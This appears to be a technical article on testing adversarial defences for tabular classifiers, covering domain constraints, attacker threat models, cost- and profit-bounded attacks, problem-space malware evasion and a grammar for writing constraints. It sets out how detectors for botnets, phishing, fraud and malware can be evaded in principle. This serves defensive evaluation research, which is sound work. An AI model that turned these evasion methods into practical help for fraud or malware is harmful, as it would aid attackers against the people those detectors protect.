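# Evaluating adversarial defences against attacks that respect feature dependencies and domain constraints

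## Why feature dependencies change a robustness test

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known examples are photographs with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Classifiers for tabular data can be attacked in the same way. They take a row of numbers and categories that describes a network flow, a loan application, a program file or a web address, and assign it a class such as "botnet" or "legitimate". In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 53 papers, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a fraud detector that stops flagging a fraudulent payment when the amount changes from 100 euros to 101.

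A defence is any change to the model, its training or the surrounding system that aims to prevent this. To test a defence, an evaluator attacks the defended model and measures the share of inputs it still classifies correctly, called the robust accuracy. The same share on unaltered inputs is the clean accuracy. In tabular data, columns depend on one another, so an attack can produce many rows that could not describe anything real. Depending on how the evaluator treats these rows, the measured robust accuracy can rise or fall by tens of percentage points.

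### The usual test and why it suits images

The standard definition comes from work on images. Let x be an input with d numerical features and true class y, and let f be the classifier. An attacker adds a change δ, which is a list of d numbers, one for each feature. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single feature, with p = 2 it is straight-line distance, and with p = 0 it is the number of features that differ. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. All changes within the budget form a ball around x, and the evaluator searches that ball for the worst case, the δ that pushes the model furthest towards an error. A model that classifies even this case correctly is robust at x.

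In practice no attack tries every point in the ball. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed one, and the evaluator usually cannot tell which. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes the bound loose.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, explain that the perturbation ball serves two purposes for images. It preserves meaning, since a person would still put the slightly altered picture in the same class, and it keeps the input from becoming noise. Both depend on pixels being able to vary independently. Raising one pixel from 120 to 123 doesn't require changing any other pixel. Any grid of values between 0 and 255 is still an image, so every point in the ball (rounding aside) is an input that a camera or file could supply.

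In tabular data, keeping a perturbation inside a small norm ball doesn't reliably preserve the correct label or keep the row valid. The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues has an example of each problem. Switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes one feature, the smallest possible change when p = 0, but it makes a different application, which a lender may rightly refuse. And if total debt is the sum of mortgage debt and card debt, a small change to only one of the three figures means the total no longer equals the sum.

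### One network flow

A detector for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control, might use the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes as features. A machine that opens 100 connections of 500 bytes each sends 50,000 bytes, which gives the row (100, 500, 50,000).

Now suppose an attack raises the number of connections to 120 and changes nothing else. The row becomes (120, 500, 50,000), which no traffic could produce, because 120 connections of 500 bytes carry 60,000 bytes. If the connection size stays at 500, the total must also rise to 60,000. This second change uses up more of the attacker's budget and may push the row back towards the class the attacker wants it to leave.

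The formal version starts from the real objects. Let Z be the problem space, here all possible traffic, and let φ be the mapping that computes features from an object: φ takes the captured packets and counts, divides and adds. Because φ computes all three numbers from the same packets, every real row satisfies total bytes = connections × bytes per connection. A condition of this sort is a domain constraint. The symbol Ω stands for the set of constraints, and x ⊨ Ω means that x satisfies all of them. The constrained test adds one requirement to the usual definition:

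f(x + δ) ≠ y, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and x + δ ⊨ Ω.

An unconstrained test omits the last condition. Simonetto and colleagues divide constraints into four types: features that the attacker cannot change, upper and lower bounds, data types (a count must be a whole number), and numerical relations between features. A small formal language can express all four. Their scoring rule favours the model, because a row that violates the constraints Ω counts as correctly classified whatever label the model gives it.

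A row that satisfies Ω is a valid example, but that does not guarantee it could exist. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) point out that valid examples and possible ones are the same only when Ω captures every constraint of the domain. φ also generally has no inverse, so we cannot recover a set of packets from the row (120, 500, 60,000), let alone show that a botnet sending them would still do its job. A problem-space attack avoids this difficulty by altering the real object and recomputing its features, so the arithmetic between features holds automatically, but someone must first write transformations that keep the object working.

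Unconstrained tests are appealing largely because they are fast. In experiments on malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) found that an unconstrained attack took 0.002 seconds per example, a constrained one 36 seconds and a problem-space one about 45 seconds.

### How impossible rows mislead in both directions

A made-up detection rule shows both errors on the same flow. Suppose the detector flags a machine when its total bytes exceed 450 times its number of connections, and the budget lets each feature change by up to 20 per cent.

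| Connections | Bytes per connection | Total bytes | Possible? | 450 × connections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | yes (original) | 45,000 | flagged |
| 120 | 500 | 50,000 | no | 54,000 | passes |
| 120 | 500 | 60,000 | yes | 54,000 | flagged |
| 100 | 440 | 44,000 | yes | 45,000 | passes |

Suppose first that the botnet's messages cannot shrink below 500 bytes. Every possible row then has a byte total of at least 500 times its number of connections, so the detector flags all of them and no real attacker escapes. An unconstrained attack still finds the impossible second row, and an evaluator who counts it wrongly concludes that the detector failed.

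Now suppose the operator can trim each message to 440 bytes, which makes the fourth row a genuine evasion. An unconstrained attack that reaches the second row first will stop there, since the prediction has already changed. A careful evaluator then notices that the second row is impossible, discards it and records the flow as one that the detector withstood. This overstates the defence's robustness, because the attack never reached the fourth row.

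The pattern is general. Write R(S) for the share of inputs that no change in a set S can make the model misclassify. Valid changes are a subset of all changes within the budget, so

R(all changes) ≤ R(valid changes).

An exhaustive unconstrained search could therefore err only by making the model look too weak. Running an unconstrained attack and keeping only its valid successes can instead make the model look too strong. The resulting robustness figure is never below R(valid changes), and it exceeds R(valid changes) by the share of inputs for which a valid adversarial example existed but the attack did not return one. Actual unconstrained attacks are not exhaustive, so their unfiltered counts can overestimate or underestimate robustness. Searching only among valid rows avoids counting invalid examples as successes, but it can still miss valid ones, and how often it does depends on the quality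 of the search.

### The five recurring datasets

Much of the evidence on constrained attacks comes from a few tabular datasets. For *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark covering more than 200 models, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) looked for public, real-world datasets with two classes and known relations between features, and found five. Each has a critical class, the one an attacker would want to escape.

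| Dataset | A row describes | Critical class | Features | Constraints | Example of a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | traffic on a university network | botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | no TCP or UDP packet exceeds 1,500 bytes |
| LCLD | a loan from Lending Club | rejected loans | 28 | 9 | the instalment follows from amount, rate and term |
| URL | a web address | phishing | 63 | 14 | the hostname is no longer than the whole address |
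| WiDS | a patient in intensive care | patients who did not survive | 186 | 31 | linear relations between clinical features |
| Malware | a Windows program file | malicious software | 24,222 | 7 | import flags set to 1 cannot outnumber the recorded imports |

The loan data show how a relation can be harder to respect than a simple sum. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the rule that links the instalment I to the loan amount L, the interest rate per period R and the number of periods T:

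I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. Extending the term to 60 months lowers the instalment to 222.44. An attack that changes the term but not the instalment therefore produces a record of a loan that nobody could have issued.

The number of constraints does not reliably indicate difficulty. Malware has only seven constraints, but each involves most of its 24,222 features. CTU has 360, and the attacker cannot change 324 of its 756 features. In LCLD, the class that the benchmark treats as rejected consists of loans that Lending Club approved but borrowers failed to repay, since the data contain only approved loans. Unlike the other datasets, WiDS has no obvious attacker, as its setting is an intensive care unit.

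Feature and constraint counts vary between publications, and the table uses those in the benchmark's main summary of its datasets. The benchmark's appendix gives 30 constraints for WiDS, as does *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The sources all give 360 constraints for CTU, but the benchmark classifies all of them as linear, whereas the 2021 paper classified 34 as non-linear. For LCLD, the appendix gives 47 features and 10 relations. The 47 features include a separate column for each category, which may explain the difference. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses six relational constraints on the benchmark's version of LCLD. Two robust accuracies on "LCLD" may therefore refer to different tests.

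### What the errors look like in measurements

The 2021 paper by Simonetto and colleagues has figures that show both errors on undefended models. For each model, the team ran an attack that ignores constraints and a genetic search that has constraint satisfaction as one of its objectives. The figures are percentages of critical-class rows.

| Model | Unconstrained attack, all successes | Unconstrained attack, valid successes | Constrained attack, valid successes |
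|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, neural network | 22.20 | 0.00 | 97.48 |
| CTU, neural network | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| LCLD, random forest | 11.86 | 0.00 | 41.51 |
| CTU, random forest | 13.02 | 0.00 | 5.41 |
| Malware, random forest | 51.99 | 0.00 | 39.30 |
| URL, random forest | 11.25 | 8.50 | 31.89 |

Running only the unconstrained attack and discarding invalid rows would have produced a large "too strong" error. An evaluator would have called five of the six models perfectly robust, but the constrained attack evaded each of them on at least some rows, and evaded the CTU network on every row.

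There is less evidence for the "too weak" error. On the CTU and Malware forests, the unconstrained attack succeeded more often than the constrained one, though none of its successes were valid. But the right-hand column counts only the successes that one genetic search found. On the CTU network, the search succeeded on 12.92 per cent of rows after 100 generations and on all of them after 1,000. Part of the apparent excess on the forests could therefore come from valid examples that the search missed.

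Later work has mostly strengthened the warning about weak searches. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto and colleagues, 2024) tested newer deep networks. One of them, RLN, correctly classified 68.3 per cent of the unaltered rows in LCLD's attacked class. An older gradient attack with the constraints built into its objective did not change that figure, but an improved version of the same attack cut it to 0.2 per cent. An attack designed to respect the constraints can therefore be too weak to reveal much about a model's robustness.

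In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation, among models with ordinary training, between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones. No fixed correction can therefore turn a result from the easier, unconstrained test into an estimate of constrained robustness, and the two tests may rank models differently. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) has since applied the same constrained definition and two of the same attacks to a newer kind of model, pre-trained for use across many tables.

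In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a tree-based classifier of network flows using 1,000 test rows. HopSkipJump, an attack from image research that needs only the model's predicted labels, changed the prediction on 81.8 per cent of rows. Most of those altered rows were invalid. The table stores the connection state, a category, as a set of columns with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, but the attack had put values as high as 247,739 in those columns. With a repair step that restored valid categories and whole numbers, the rate was 42.9 per cent.

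Silva and colleagues also combine their results into a score from 0 to 100, which discounts changes that are invalid or implausibly large. Under the most effective attacks in each group, the classifier scored 73 with the original image attacks and 13 with attacks suited to tables. A user who read only the first score would deploy the model as robust. Even 73 understates how robust the image attacks made the model look, because the score averages three measures of damage and the discount applies to only two. Those two fell below 1 per cent, and the score would have been near 100 without the third, the undiscounted loss of accuracy.

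The comparison has two limitations. First, the gap between 73 and 13 reflects a better attack as well as better constraints, because the most damaging of the suitable attacks was built for tabular data and had no counterpart in the other group. Second, the repair step enforced rules only on single features. The experiment, which used one model with four features, therefore shows what happens when an evaluator ignores data types, but it does not test relations between features, such as the one between connections and total bytes. The 2021 results remain the more direct evidence on those relations.

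### The defences under test

Defences for tabular classifiers include adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples throughout training and fits the model to them. For each training input x with label y, it finds the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) that any perturbation δ in an allowed set S can cause, and it chooses the model parameters θ that minimise the average of these losses. Adversarial retraining is a simpler variant in which the developer generates the examples once, adds them to the training data and trains the model again.

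A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated set alters the prediction. Rejection defences inspect each input and refuse suspicious ones, such as rows that violate a known constraint. Restriction defences limit what an attacker can usefully alter. They either withhold features from the model or add new features that tie existing ones together, as the engineered constraints do in the 2021 paper by Simonetto and colleagues.

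A defence of any family needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that particular defence. For a tabular model, that knowledge has to include the constraints. Suppose an attack is designed with knowledge of how a rejection filter works but keeps proposing flows of 120 connections, 500 bytes each and 50,000 bytes in total. The filter will reject every one because the total should be 60,000 bytes, but those rejections are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who keeps the totals consistent.

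## Deciding what the attacker wants, knows and can change

An evaluator has to describe the attacker before choosing an attack. This description, called the threat model, covers the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, control over each feature, and budget. The same classifier can look almost perfectly robust under one threat model and almost useless under another.

### The goal

Most tests on tabular data attack only the critical class. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper on the same attack, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues start from bad loans, botnet traffic and phishing addresses and try to move them into the other class. This choice follows the attacker's incentives. A borrower gains nothing from making a sound application look risky, so a test that included such rows would also count errors that no attacker wants to cause.

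The evaluator should attack the legitimate class as well as the malicious one when an attacker could benefit from false alarms. A business might want a rival's web address classified as phishing, and an intruder might overwhelm analysts with alerts about harmless traffic. With more than two classes, the attacker may need the classifier to choose a particular wrong class. For example, ransomware classified as a minor nuisance program still triggers an alert, but the response may be slower.

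Defining a successful attack also requires deciding whether altering a row can change its true label. Simonetto and colleagues assume that the altered row keeps its original label, so any change of prediction is an error. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) drop this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. They treat an attack as a threat whenever the attacker can make the change, can afford it and gets the desired decision.

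The two rules give the same result for phishing, because a disguised phishing page still steals passwords, but they can give different results for loans. An applicant who pays off a credit card to win approval may have become more likely to repay, in which case the approval is correct. An evaluator of a credit model can limit the attacker to changes that don't affect repayment, such as the weekday of the application, or accept that some attacks recorded as successes are correct approvals.

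### Knowledge of the model, the data and the constraints

In a 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues define ten threat models, made up of five levels of access, each with and without knowledge of the domain constraints. In three of the five levels, the attacker has no access to the model, so they train a substitute, attack it, and submit the results to the real model, hoping it makes the same mistakes.

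The table gives robust accuracy on the critical class, in per cent, for three models with ordinary training. RLN and VIME are neural-network designs for tabular data. The first figure in each pair is for an attacker who knows the constraints, and the second is for one who does not.

| Level | Access to the model | Access to data | URL, RLN | LCLD, RLN | CTU, VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | | 94.4 | 68.1 | 95.1 |
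| A | full, with gradients | all training data | 12.3 / 22.4 | 0.1 / 54.2 | 40.8 / 95.0 |
| B | queries only | all training data | 23.6 / 24.3 | 0.6 / 54.2 | 40.8 / 95.0 |
| C | none, uses a substitute | all training data | 39.7 / 43.1 | 18.5 / 67.3 | 95.1 / 95.1 |
| D | none, uses a substitute | part of the training data | 53.3 / 58.9 | 30.9 / 67.9 | 95.1 / 95.1 |
| E | none, uses a substitute | similar data from elsewhere | 51.8 / 53.0 | 23.1 / 68.0 | 95.1 / 95.1 |

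The level B figures come from a genetic search that uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. The preprint has no result labelled as level B without constraints, so the second figures come from the same search with the constraints removed.

Giving the attacker full access to the model is the natural default for testing a defence, because the evaluator already has the model and the result does not depend on keeping it secret.

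Query access is a suitable assumption for a service that answers outsiders, such as an online loan quote. The evaluator has to state what each answer reveals and how many queries the attacker may make. Simonetto and colleagues describe level B as returning only the yes-or-no decision, but their search uses the predicted probability, so their figures apply to a system that discloses that probability. The number of queries can decide the outcome. On CTU, the RLN model kept a robust accuracy of 94.0 per cent against a search of 10,000 calls and 1.0 per cent against one of 40,000. The level A attack on that model included only the shorter search and also left accuracy at 94.0 per cent, so an attacker with full access appeared far weaker than one with only query access and a longer search.

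Attacks built on a substitute model are a suitable test for a detector that outsiders can neither inspect nor query, but the result depends heavily on the substitute. For RLN on the URL data at level C, robust accuracy ranged from 16.9 to 63.0 per cent across random seeds and two substitute designs, so a test with a single substitute is weak evidence. Better data did not reliably strengthen the attack, as similar data from elsewhere produced a stronger attack on LCLD than part of the real training set did. An attacker who cannot check results against the real model may also aim well past the decision boundary. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) allows for this with a margin κ, so that an attack succeeds only if the target class outscores every other class by more than κ.

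Simonetto and colleagues conclude that an attacker "absolutely needs domain knowledge". Their LCLD results support this: under full access, robust accuracy was 0.1 per cent when the attacker knew the constraints and 54.2 per cent when it didn't. The URL results give it little support, since at level C the difference was 3.4 points for RLN, and for VIME the attacker that didn't know the constraints did slightly better.

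Part of the LCLD effect also comes from the scoring rule, which counts every invalid row as a failed attack. That rule is reasonable when the attacker types numbers into a form that checks their validity. It suits a botnet operator poorly, because real traffic obeys the arithmetic of packets and bytes even if the operator knows nothing about it. The "no domain knowledge" variants therefore belong in tests where the attacker submits feature values directly.

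### Control over each feature

The evaluator next records who sets each feature. A loan applicant chooses the amount and the term. In the LCLD data, Simonetto and colleagues hold 19 features constant because Lending Club controls them. Some features in the URL data, such as a page's search ranking or its presence in domain-name records, come from outside services. A phisher cannot set a ranking directly but might gain one by buying an old domain, so the evaluator sometimes has to judge whether a feature is outside the attacker's control by the time and money needed to change it.

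An attacker may also be able to change a feature in only one direction. In CTU the attacker can add connections but not remove them, and a malware author can often add a function call to a program more safely than delete one.

Features that the system computes internally should be recomputed after every change to the raw inputs. For example, a bank may turn an application into ratios and scores that the applicant never sees. If the evaluator freezes these at their original values, many changes the applicant could make become invalid, and the model looks more robust than it is. If the attack can set them freely, it produces rows that could not occur. Recomputing them is right even if the attacker doesn't know the formula, because the bank applies it anyway. In the 2023 preprint, a repair step recomputes features that an equation determines and overwrites their old values.

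Kireev and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the features an attacker can change by setting all of them to zero in training and testing. This leaves their assumed attacker nothing to change. Accuracy fell from 77.5 to 77.3 per cent on Twitter bots, from 75.5 to 68.5 on card fraud and from 68.0 to 55.6 on home loans. A defence less accurate than this reduced model is not worth having. On the Twitter data, no defence had room to improve on it. The comparison only holds if the list of changeable features is complete, because a real attacker can still change a feature wrongly marked as fixed.

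### Distance, importance or money

The simplest budget is a limit on the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, of the change to rescaled features. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one feature by half its range or 25 features by a tenth each. Gradient attacks handle this budget easily, and results can be compared across studies that use the same one. Simonetto and colleagues use 0.5 throughout their main experiments and argue that L2 is the most relevant distance for data with categorical features.

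The size of the budget has no natural meaning, however, and it can determine the result. When the attacker knew the constraints and had full access, an adversarially trained RLN on the URL data had a robust accuracy of 83.2 per cent at a budget of 0.25, 56.2 per cent at 0.5 and 22.3 per cent at 1.0. On LCLD, the adversarially trained RLN's robust accuracy fell only from 67.2 to 65.6 per cent over the same range. An evaluator who uses a norm should therefore report results for several budgets.

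A norm also treats changes of the same size as equally hard to make. After rescaling, a change to the recorded phone type and a change to the recorded income may be equally large, but the first takes a minute and the second may require forged documents.

Some researchers weight the norm by feature importance. Kireev and colleagues describe two such attacks, by Ballet and colleagues (2019) and Cartella and colleagues (2021), which allow larger changes to features that correlate weakly with the outcome, so that the changes are inconspicuous. This makes sense if a human reviewer looks at the most predictive fields and ignores the rest. But feature importance is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, since a feature can be highly predictive and easy to fake. Kireev and colleagues also point out that neither method guarantees that the altered row is feasible.

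Their own proposal is to measure the budget in money. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning row x into row x′, which they take to be the sum of the costs of changing each feature. The costs need not be symmetric, so raising a value can cost more than lowering it. A cost-bounded attacker looks for any feasible x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where F is the classifier's decision, y is the original class and ε is now a sum of money. This attacker spends up to the same limit on every row, whatever the row is worth. A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g(x′) from a successful attack and proceeds only if the profit reaches a chosen margin τ:

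g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If the changes leave the gain as it was, this amounts to a separate budget of g(x) − τ for each row.

Suppose a detector flags a fraudster's $200 payment on a stolen card. The fraudster could get the payment through with a different card for $20 and a new SIM card for $10, a total cost of $30 that leaves a profit of $170. An attacker who wants at least $150 from each fraud would go ahead, but one who wants at least $180 would give up because they could spend no more than $20. The next table adds a smaller payment with the same cost of evasion and a larger one that the detector checks more strictly.

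| Payment | Cost of evading | Profit | Cost-bounded, ε = $30 | Utility-bounded, τ = $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $30 | −$5 | attacks | does not attack |
| $200 | $30 | $170 | attacks | attacks |
| $2,000 | $300 | $1,700 | does not attack | attacks |

The cost-bounded test counts a fraud that loses the fraudster money as a success and misses the most damaging fraud. The profit calculation can also include the risk of getting caught. If the $200 payment clears with probability q and the fraudster pays the $30 either way, the expected profit is 200q − 30, which is positive only when q exceeds 15 per cent.

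### What the cost and utility experiments found

In 2022, Kireev and colleagues tested both attackers on about 3,400 Twitter accounts, 600,000 card transactions and 300,000 home-loan applications. They took prices from darknet markets where they could. For card fraud, they assumed that faking the device type costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a different type of card $20. Their attack changes one feature at a time, picking the change that raises the model's score most per dollar.

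On undefended models, the two ways of setting the budget sometimes gave very different success rates. Averaged over three kinds of model, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of Twitter accounts with a cost limit of 1,000, but on only 22 per cent when the attacker could not spend more than the gain. The gain was the account's number of followers, so the 22 per cent figure depends on treating one follower as worth one unit of cost. On card fraud the rates were close, at 57 per cent with a $30 limit and 56 per cent when the attacker had to break even. Against one neural network, TabNet, the attack succeeded on nearly every test transaction, fraudulent or legitimate, that the model had classified correctly, with an average profit of $125.

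The team then trained models against each attacker. Training against a cost-bounded attacker worked when the real attacker was also cost-bounded and had no more money than the defender assumed. It did little against profit-seeking attackers on the home-loan data, and at one setting it increased their profit. Training against a utility-bounded attacker helped against both kinds, and Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know which to expect. With a profit margin of $1 million, it cut the attacker's success rate on home loans by 40 per cent without reducing accuracy.

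These results depend on the cost assigned to changing each feature. The defender needs only a lower bound on each cost, since a model that withstands an attack when changes are cheap also withstands it when they cost more. If a cost is set too high, the evaluation can miss real attacks. The experiments also avoided features that depend on one another and treated the changeable ones as independent, which is a more serious limit for tests with domain constraints. Pricing each feature separately overcharges the attacker when one action changes several features. For example, a botnet operator who opens 20 more connections also raises the byte total, but should pay only once for the action. For such data, the evaluator should assign costs to actions and recompute the features after each action.

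### When to alter the real object

Measuring an attacker's effort by the actions taken, rather than the feature columns changed, is a step towards the problem space. The last step is to carry out those actions on real files or traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues name four conditions that anyone designing such an attack should define in advance.

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code to an app but not removing any.
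- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. Because nobody can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, the attacker runs a set of tests and requires the original and the altered object to behave alike on all of them.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This usually takes human judges.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives ordinary cleaning before the model sees the object. An app can declare permissions it never uses, for example, but a tool that strips unused permissions undoes the attack.

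The botnet operator could pad messages or open extra connections. The bots must still receive their orders, the traffic should not look odd to an analyst, and the padding is useless if a gateway removes it.

Modifying a real object can also change features the attacker did not target, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, an attacker may want to add a web address to an Android app because the detector associates it with harmless software. If the attacker copies the address from a harmless app together with the code around it, that code adds other features, which may raise or lower the detector's score. A feature-space budget is then less meaningful, because the attacker cares whether the app works and evades detection, not how many features change.

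Problem-space attacks are worth the extra effort when no one can reliably build an object from a valid feature row, as with software, or when the written constraints probably miss something important. When the attacker fills in the features directly, as on a loan form, a constrained feature-space attack closely approximates a real one. Simonetto and colleagues used constrained feature-space attacks for all three of their datasets, including network traffic, relying on an earlier finding by Dyrmishi and colleagues that these attacks can substitute for problem-space ones.

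Results from a problem-space attack can also mislead if researchers check the conditions carelessly. Using 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues reported evading DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, and a hardened version of it, in a few minutes per app. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) dispute how well such attacks work in practice. They found that copying large pieces of code between apps often produces an app that cannot be rebuilt, and they rate the share of working apps from the 2019 method as low. They argue that earlier studies overestimated success because many checked only that an app installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background, so such a check would not show that it had stopped working.

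Scano and colleagues instead run the original and altered apps and compare their execution logs and Android API calls. They have a stake in the criticism because they propose a competing attack, but that attack passed the stricter test and still evaded four detectors at high rates. Their work casts more doubt on the older success rates than on whether evasion is possible.

### Whether real attackers search this way

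Some researchers doubt that attackers work this way. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". Working with industry, they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients and normally cannot query it, and its features constrain one another. On this view, the most practical attacks are blind changes that need no knowledge of the model.

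Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the doubt into a cost calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the ordinary model's error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when

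z = pA.

If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must keep at least 94.05 per cent accuracy to be worthwhile, even before the extra cost of training it. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one. In the 2023 preprint of the article, they also examined reported real-world attacks and found that some would not serve a real attacker's goals and that academics had staged others without malice.

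The answer changes when a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If it does k times as much harm, the same equation gives z = kpA / (1 − p + kp), and with k = 10 the robust model can lose 8.7 points of accuracy and still break even. Fraud and malware detection, where attackers are common and successful attacks do a lot of harm, are the most likely exceptions to the general advice.

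The absence of known gradient attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. A victim who recovers an evasive file usually can't tell how the attacker found it. More importantly, attackers can succeed without gradients. In the 2023 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, the gradient attacks did not reduce accuracy on CTU, while a search using only model outputs cut one model's accuracy from 95.1 to 40.8 per cent. Kireev and colleagues found that their gradient-free search beat a gradient attack on TabNet in success rate and cost.

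An evaluator can use gradients to quickly find weak points that an attacker might reach by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as one who runs the same search but tries random changes and keeps the best. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, adds that gradients remain useful on hand-built features provided the attacker can make the resulting changes in a real file.

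Claiming that a defence works therefore still requires a worst-case test, because a defence that stops only clumsy attackers may fail against a patient one. The test should assume the worst about the attacker's knowledge and search effort, but it should not grant powers the attacker lacks, such as editing the bank's own records or sending 50,000 bytes in 120 connections of 500 bytes each. Running a blind attack as well gives a separate estimate of the damage to expect from the attackers Apruzzese and colleagues have in mind.

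## Writing the constraints and checking them

After establishing what the attacker can change, the evaluator has to write the dependencies between features as rules that a program can check. These rules determine which altered rows count as successful attacks, so a mistake in them changes the measured robustness even when the model and the attack stay the same.

### Four kinds of rule and a grammar for them

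The examples below come from the loan and URL datasets described earlier and from a set of phishing pages that Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) used to test their attack system, CaFA. One feature of the phishing pages records whether the code uses the "mailto" function. It can only be 0 or 1, so a row with the value 0.5 can't describe a real page.

| Kind | Dataset | Rule in words | Formula |
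|---|---|---|---|
| Immutability | LCLD | each of the 19 features that Lending Club controls keeps its original value | f = xᵢ |
| Bounds | LCLD | each feature stays within the range seen in the training data | min ≤ f ≤ max |
| Type | Phishing pages | the "mailto" flag is 0 or 1 | f ∈ {0, 1} |
| Relation | URL | the hostname is no longer than the whole address | hostname length ≤ address length |

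The grammar that Simonetto and colleagues published in 2021 covers all four kinds in two lines. The vertical bars separate alternatives.

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⋈ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

A rule ω can be two rules joined by "and" or "or", a list of permitted values, or two numerical expressions compared using ⋈, which stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. An expression ψ can be a constant c, the value f of a feature in the altered row, the value xᵢ of feature i in the original row, or two expressions joined by ⊕, which stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Including the original row lets the evaluator write rules about how features change. In CTU, for example, the attacker cannot remove connections, so the altered count must be at least the original count.

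The grammar has no "if … then", but the evaluator can build one from "or". Seven of the 14 URL rules have this form. For example, the rule that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash becomes the condition that the count of "http" is at most 0 or the count of slashes is above 0. The grammar also has no powers, which the instalment formula uses. If the lender offers only 36 and 60 months, the evaluator can write a separate rule for each term, with the power as repeated multiplication, and join the two with "or".

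### Turning a rule into a penalty

A yes-or-no check doesn't show an attack how to fix an invalid row. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each rule into a penalty, a number that is zero when the rule holds and grows as the row gets further from satisfying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | the absolute difference between ψ₁ and ψ₂ |
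| f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | the distance from f to the nearest permitted value |
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | the sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties |

The penalty for a whole row is the sum over all its rules. Take the earlier loan of $10,000 at 1 per cent a month, with instalments of $332.14 over 36 months and $222.44 over 60. If an attacker changes only the term, the penalty is

|332.14 − 222.44| = 109.70.

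Either lowering the instalment to $222.44 or raising the loan to $14,931 brings the penalty to zero, but the two corrections describe different applications. The lender calculates the instalment, so that is the column to recompute.

A penalty can be much smaller than the change needed to fix the row. For example, an address with one "http" and no slashes has a penalty of 1 on the first half of the "or" rule and τ on the second, so the row's penalty is only τ, although fixing it takes a whole extra character. A program that ignores penalties below some tolerance may then accept the row. Writing "at least 1 slash" instead of "more than 0" avoids this by raising the penalty to 1.

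Penalties also have units, so in a plain sum an instalment that is wrong by $109.70 outweighs a debt-to-income ratio that is wrong by 0.5, even though the second error may be far more absurd. Simonetto and colleagues assume features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which reduces the problem. An evaluator working in original units can divide each penalty by the typical size of the quantity.

The penalty only guides the search. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues separately check each finished row against the constraints themselves.

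### Rules from experts and documentation

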